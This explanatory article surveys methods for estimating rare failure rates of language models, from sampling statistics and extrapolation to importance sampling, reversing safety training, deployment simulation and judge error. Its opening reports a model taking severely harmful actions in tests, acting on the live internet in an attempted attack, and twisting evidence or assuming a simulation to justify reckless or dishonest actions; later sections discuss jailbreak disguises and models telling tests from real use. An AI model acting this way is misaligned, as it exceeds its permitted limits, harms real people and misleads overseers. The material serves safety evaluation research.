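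Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. When it built such a test afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the program running the test tries to provoke bad behavior. Still, the failure seems to have been rare mainly because models seldom encountered this situation.

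Anthropic had prepared a few training tasks that were impossible to complete because of a legitimate obstacle. They would have rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. Anthropic left these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake.

In a later experiment, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from halfway through reinforcement learning and trained it with more tasks of this kind. It measured how far the model twisted evidence to justify its actions, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The average was about 5.2 at the halfway point, 2.8 after the additional tasks and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This supports the idea that wider coverage would have helped. But Anthropic had also changed the rewards in the released version to discourage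 unnecessary questions, so the tasks may not account for the whole difference.

Anthropic thinks training may also make its models too ready to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many training tasks use mock websites, where that assumption is correct. Mythos 5 used this assumption to justify reckless or dishonest actions in about 0.025% of its training episodes, though less often as training went on. Anthropic found no single root cause.

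The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its test conditions are deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. A technical paper quoted by Willison counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attempted attack. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

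The internet access was intentional this time, so a correct configuration would not have prevented the behavior. AISI is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people. If the model did not recognize this, it needed training on situations where the evidence is mixed and the targets turn out to be real. If it did, it needed more practice in giving up on a task, which the tasks Anthropic left out were meant to teach.

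## Measuring failure rates too low to sample

In the test that Anthropic built after the cybersecurity incidents, harmful actions were easy to measure because Mythos 5 took them in most runs. But if a model fails once in a million runs, a test with a few hundred runs will almost certainly show no failures. Developers then need some other way to tell a safe model from one that didn't happen to fail during the test.

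### What a clean test shows

Worst-group accuracy doesn't have this problem, because the Waterbirds test set includes plenty of images of waterbirds on land. If a classifier gets 85% of 400 such images right, its true accuracy on the group is probably between 81% and 89%. Although the group is rare in the training data, errors within it are common enough to measure with a sample of this size. A language model that fails on one prompt in a million, however, has only a 0.04% chance of failing at least once in 400 trials.

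At a failure rate of $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$. This chance drops to 5% when $pn = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion queries |
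|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Safety tests often fall near the top of this table. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no cases of one kind of misbehavior in 2,800 runs. That result is compatible with a rate of about one in 930.

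When neither of two models fails a test, the test also can't show which one is safer. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through its running time. With 2,000 samples per model, they typically saw no failures from either the original or the fine-tuned version, and they needed a few hundred thousand to confirm that the fine-tuning had helped. Measuring a failure rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, which means 100 million trials if the rate is one in a million.

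The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three million rewordings of the same request would provide little evidence about other requests.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues get more information from a small test by measuring how close each prompt comes to causing a failure. In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model and gives a number even if the model would almost never write the sentence. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory suggests that for the highest scores, the share of prompts above a given score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

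$$\ln \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer prompts. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability $p$ of 0.001, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 0.01. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, $p$ is about 0.13 for the most dangerous prompt in 100,000 and about 0.26 for the most dangerous in a million.

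Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

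The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, so extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion remains untested. The method also requires the test prompts to come from the same distribution as the later ones. If one prompt in ten million contains a backdoor trigger, the ten highest scores among 1,000 ordinary prompts will probably not reveal it.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

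Importance sampling draws outputs from a different distribution $q$ in which failures are common, then corrects for having done so. If $p(y)$ is the original model's probability of output $y$, and $\Phi(y)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from $N$ samples is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q.$$

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under $p$ and one in ten under $q$. A sample of 1,000 answers from $q$ contains about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.00001, so the estimate is one in a million. RePULSe uses similar weights to train a model instead of measuring its failure rate.

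The estimate can be badly wrong if $q$ misses some forms of the failure. Suppose two harmful answers are equally likely, and $q$ makes only one of them common. The estimate will then usually be half the true rate, and you can't detect the error from the sample. If the other answer does appear among the 1,000 samples, its weight of about 1 raises the estimate to about one in 1,000.

In an early use of importance sampling on language models, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs make a particular token the model's most likely next token. Later methods mostly keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often sampled responses are bad.

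Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create $q$ by changing the model's own weights. In each of 300 rounds, they draw 128 outputs from the current version of $q$ and adjust it to increase the average of

$$S(y) - \lambda R(y).$$

The term $S$ rewards progress toward the event, and $R$ penalizes distance from the original model, measured by KL divergence at every token. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when a few samples start to dominate the importance weights. After training, Yang and colleagues draw new samples from $q$ to compute the estimate.

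They tested the method mainly on estimating the probability that a particular token appears in a short text. This isn't a safety failure, but they could calculate its true probability accurately by adding up the chances that the model gives the token at each step, even if it never samples the token. For GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. For 50-token texts and events at the more common end of that range, the method needed about 1,100 samples after training to get within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even including training, the method used about 950 times less computation.

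The efficiency gains were much smaller when the event required three different words. They were at most 35-fold when the words had to appear in a fixed order, and 11-fold when any order counted. For the more common of these events, direct sampling was more efficient. Harmful answers probably resemble these compound events more than single words, since a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. Someone also has to design $S$ to favor all the important forms of the failure. For an agent that gains extra permissions and deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command, but they haven't tested the method on this kind of failure.

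An alternative is to revise sampled texts repeatedly, favoring revisions that move a chosen score toward extreme values. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study unusually difficult text from a small model that writes children's stories. Yang and colleagues tried it on their token events and found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

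### Reversing the safety training

Reichherzer and colleagues make failures common by reversing the change that safety training made. Let $p_M$ be the model before this training and $p_N$ the model after it. Their amplify-locate-estimate method (ALE) builds a family of models with next-token probabilities

$$p_\alpha(u) \propto p_M(u)\left(\frac{p_M(u)}{p_N(u)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the safety-trained model and $\alpha = 0$ the original. Higher values continue in the unsafe direction. The method then has three steps:

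1. Amplify: increase $\alpha$ until the failure becomes common.
2. Locate: choose a value of $\alpha$ where the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to rise in a straight line. The method judges this from how far the outputs have moved from the original model's, so nobody has to label them.
3. Estimate: label 1,024 outputs at that value. The share of failures gives the rate, and their token probabilities give the slope of the line, which leads back to the safety-trained model.

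In the example with secret codes, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at $\alpha = 4.5$. If the slope were 1.5, the rate for the safety-trained model would be $0.121 \times e^{-1.5 \times 5.5}$, or about 3 in 100,000. A slope 10% steeper would cut this estimate by more than half, so the method depends on measuring the slope accurately. It also depends on the line staying straight.

Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. The two worst were about eight times too low and five times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same labelled outputs. On one programming task, none of the programs that failed under amplification matched those that failed in direct sampling. On that task, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was within about 30%.

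This is good evidence that extrapolation can work when importance sampling misses forms of a failure. But all the tests used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code, and the rarest rates were a few in 100,000. The method also needs the full token probabilities of the model before and after safety training, which outside testers usually can't get for a commercial system.

### Climbing toward severe behavior

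Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and answers. Their method, RARETRAP, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

RARETRAP starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most severe answers. It then varies these prompts, accepting only new ones whose answers are at least as severe, until it has 1,000 again. Each step represents a probability of one in ten.

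In one test, Eshra and colleagues used RARETRAP to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, produced at least 20,000 tokens. The intermediate thresholds of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens each contributed a factor of 0.1, and about a third of the final set reached the target, so the estimate is $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with the same number would have produced only one or two such answers. In four settings where they could compare the two methods, RARETRAP's average estimates agreed with direct sampling.

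These rates don't apply to ordinary use. The prompts are 40-token strings that RARETRAP derives from random numbers and the vocabulary of a second language model. Changing that model changed some estimates more than 50-fold. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as controlled reference measures. The method also needs a score that rises gradually toward the failure. Length works well because an 8,000-token answer is closer to 20,000 tokens than a 900-token answer is. But two refusals of a request for weapon instructions may look equally safe even if one prompt is much closer to succeeding.

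### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI gets more realistic prompts from past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and have the new model write the next answer. An automatic grader then counts 20 kinds of misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses the method alongside its other checks before a release.

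A simulated deployment also looks less like a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional evaluation runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%. The simulation was less accurate at forecasting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were closer than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but no closer on average. The largest error was for using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The forecast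 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to reduce.

The simulation still samples conversations directly, so it will probably miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. Even then, old conversations may not trigger failures that depend on a new model's abilities.

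### Attackers change the distribution

These methods all estimate a failure rate for a fixed prompt or a fixed distribution of prompts. An attacker looks for whatever prompt works. If $D$ is the distribution of prompts in ordinary use and $A$ is the set of prompts an attacker can find, the two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[p(x)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{x \in A}\, p(x).$$

A model's overall failure rate can fall sharply while its failure rate on the worst group of inputs stays the same. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to disguise a harmful request, and a model always complies with ten of them. Nine of these each appear in one query per 100,000, and the tenth appears in one per ten million. The overall failure rate is about 0.009%. Developers then train the model to refuse the nine common disguises, and the overall rate falls about 900-fold, to one in ten million, but the model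 still complies every time it sees the tenth.

An attacker who tries all 1,000 disguises will still succeed every time. The training lengthens the search from an average of 91 attempts to about 500. Redwood measured this kind of improvement when it timed its contractors. But if the attacker publishes the remaining disguise and it spreads to one query in 10,000, the overall failure rate rises to 0.01%, slightly higher than before the training.

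Defenses that look strong against one set of attacks have often done much worse against attacks that adapt. Continuous adversarial training held up well against GCG but not against PAIR, and experts outside Anthropic's prize program found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed.

### Judges that mistake harmless answers for harmful ones

All these measurements also depend on recognizing a failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under five kinds of attack. StrongREJECT had classified all these answers as harmful, but people agreed for only 1,437 of them, or 22%. The paper pairs its percentages with the opposite counts, but its statement that the most harmless rating was the most common supports this reading.

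The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was often close to 50%, and the HarmBench classifier scored between 45% and 58% on answers to direct requests, depending on the model. Combining judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. In one comparison, best-of-N looked like the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

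These figures exaggerate how bad judges are on ordinary answers, because the sample left out everything StrongREJECT had rated safe, including the plain refusals that are easiest to judge. This omission also means the study can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms on refusals are very rare. In their study, StrongREJECT flagged none of the roughly 100,000 answers that a Llama-3 model with continuous adversarial training gave under best-of-N. By the rule of three, the judge's false-alarm rate on such answers was probably below 0.003%.

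The errors still make differences of a few points between defenses hard to interpret. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 5% of attacks, but because of their writing styles, the judge wrongly flags 6% of one model's harmless answers and 2% of the other's. Even if the judge catches every harmful answer, the measured attack success rates are 10.7% and 6.9%. The second model appears safer by almost four points, more than many of WARDEN's gains, although the two are equally safe. A larger sample would only make this false difference look more certain.

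At very low failure rates, false alarms can outnumber real failures. If one answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one in 10,000, three million answers will produce about 300 false alarms and three real failures. People can check the flagged answers by hand, but not the millions that the judge passed as safe. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, finding no confirmed failures in three million answers puts the upper bound on the failure rate at two in a million instead of one. If it always misses a particular kind of harm, the test sets no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.
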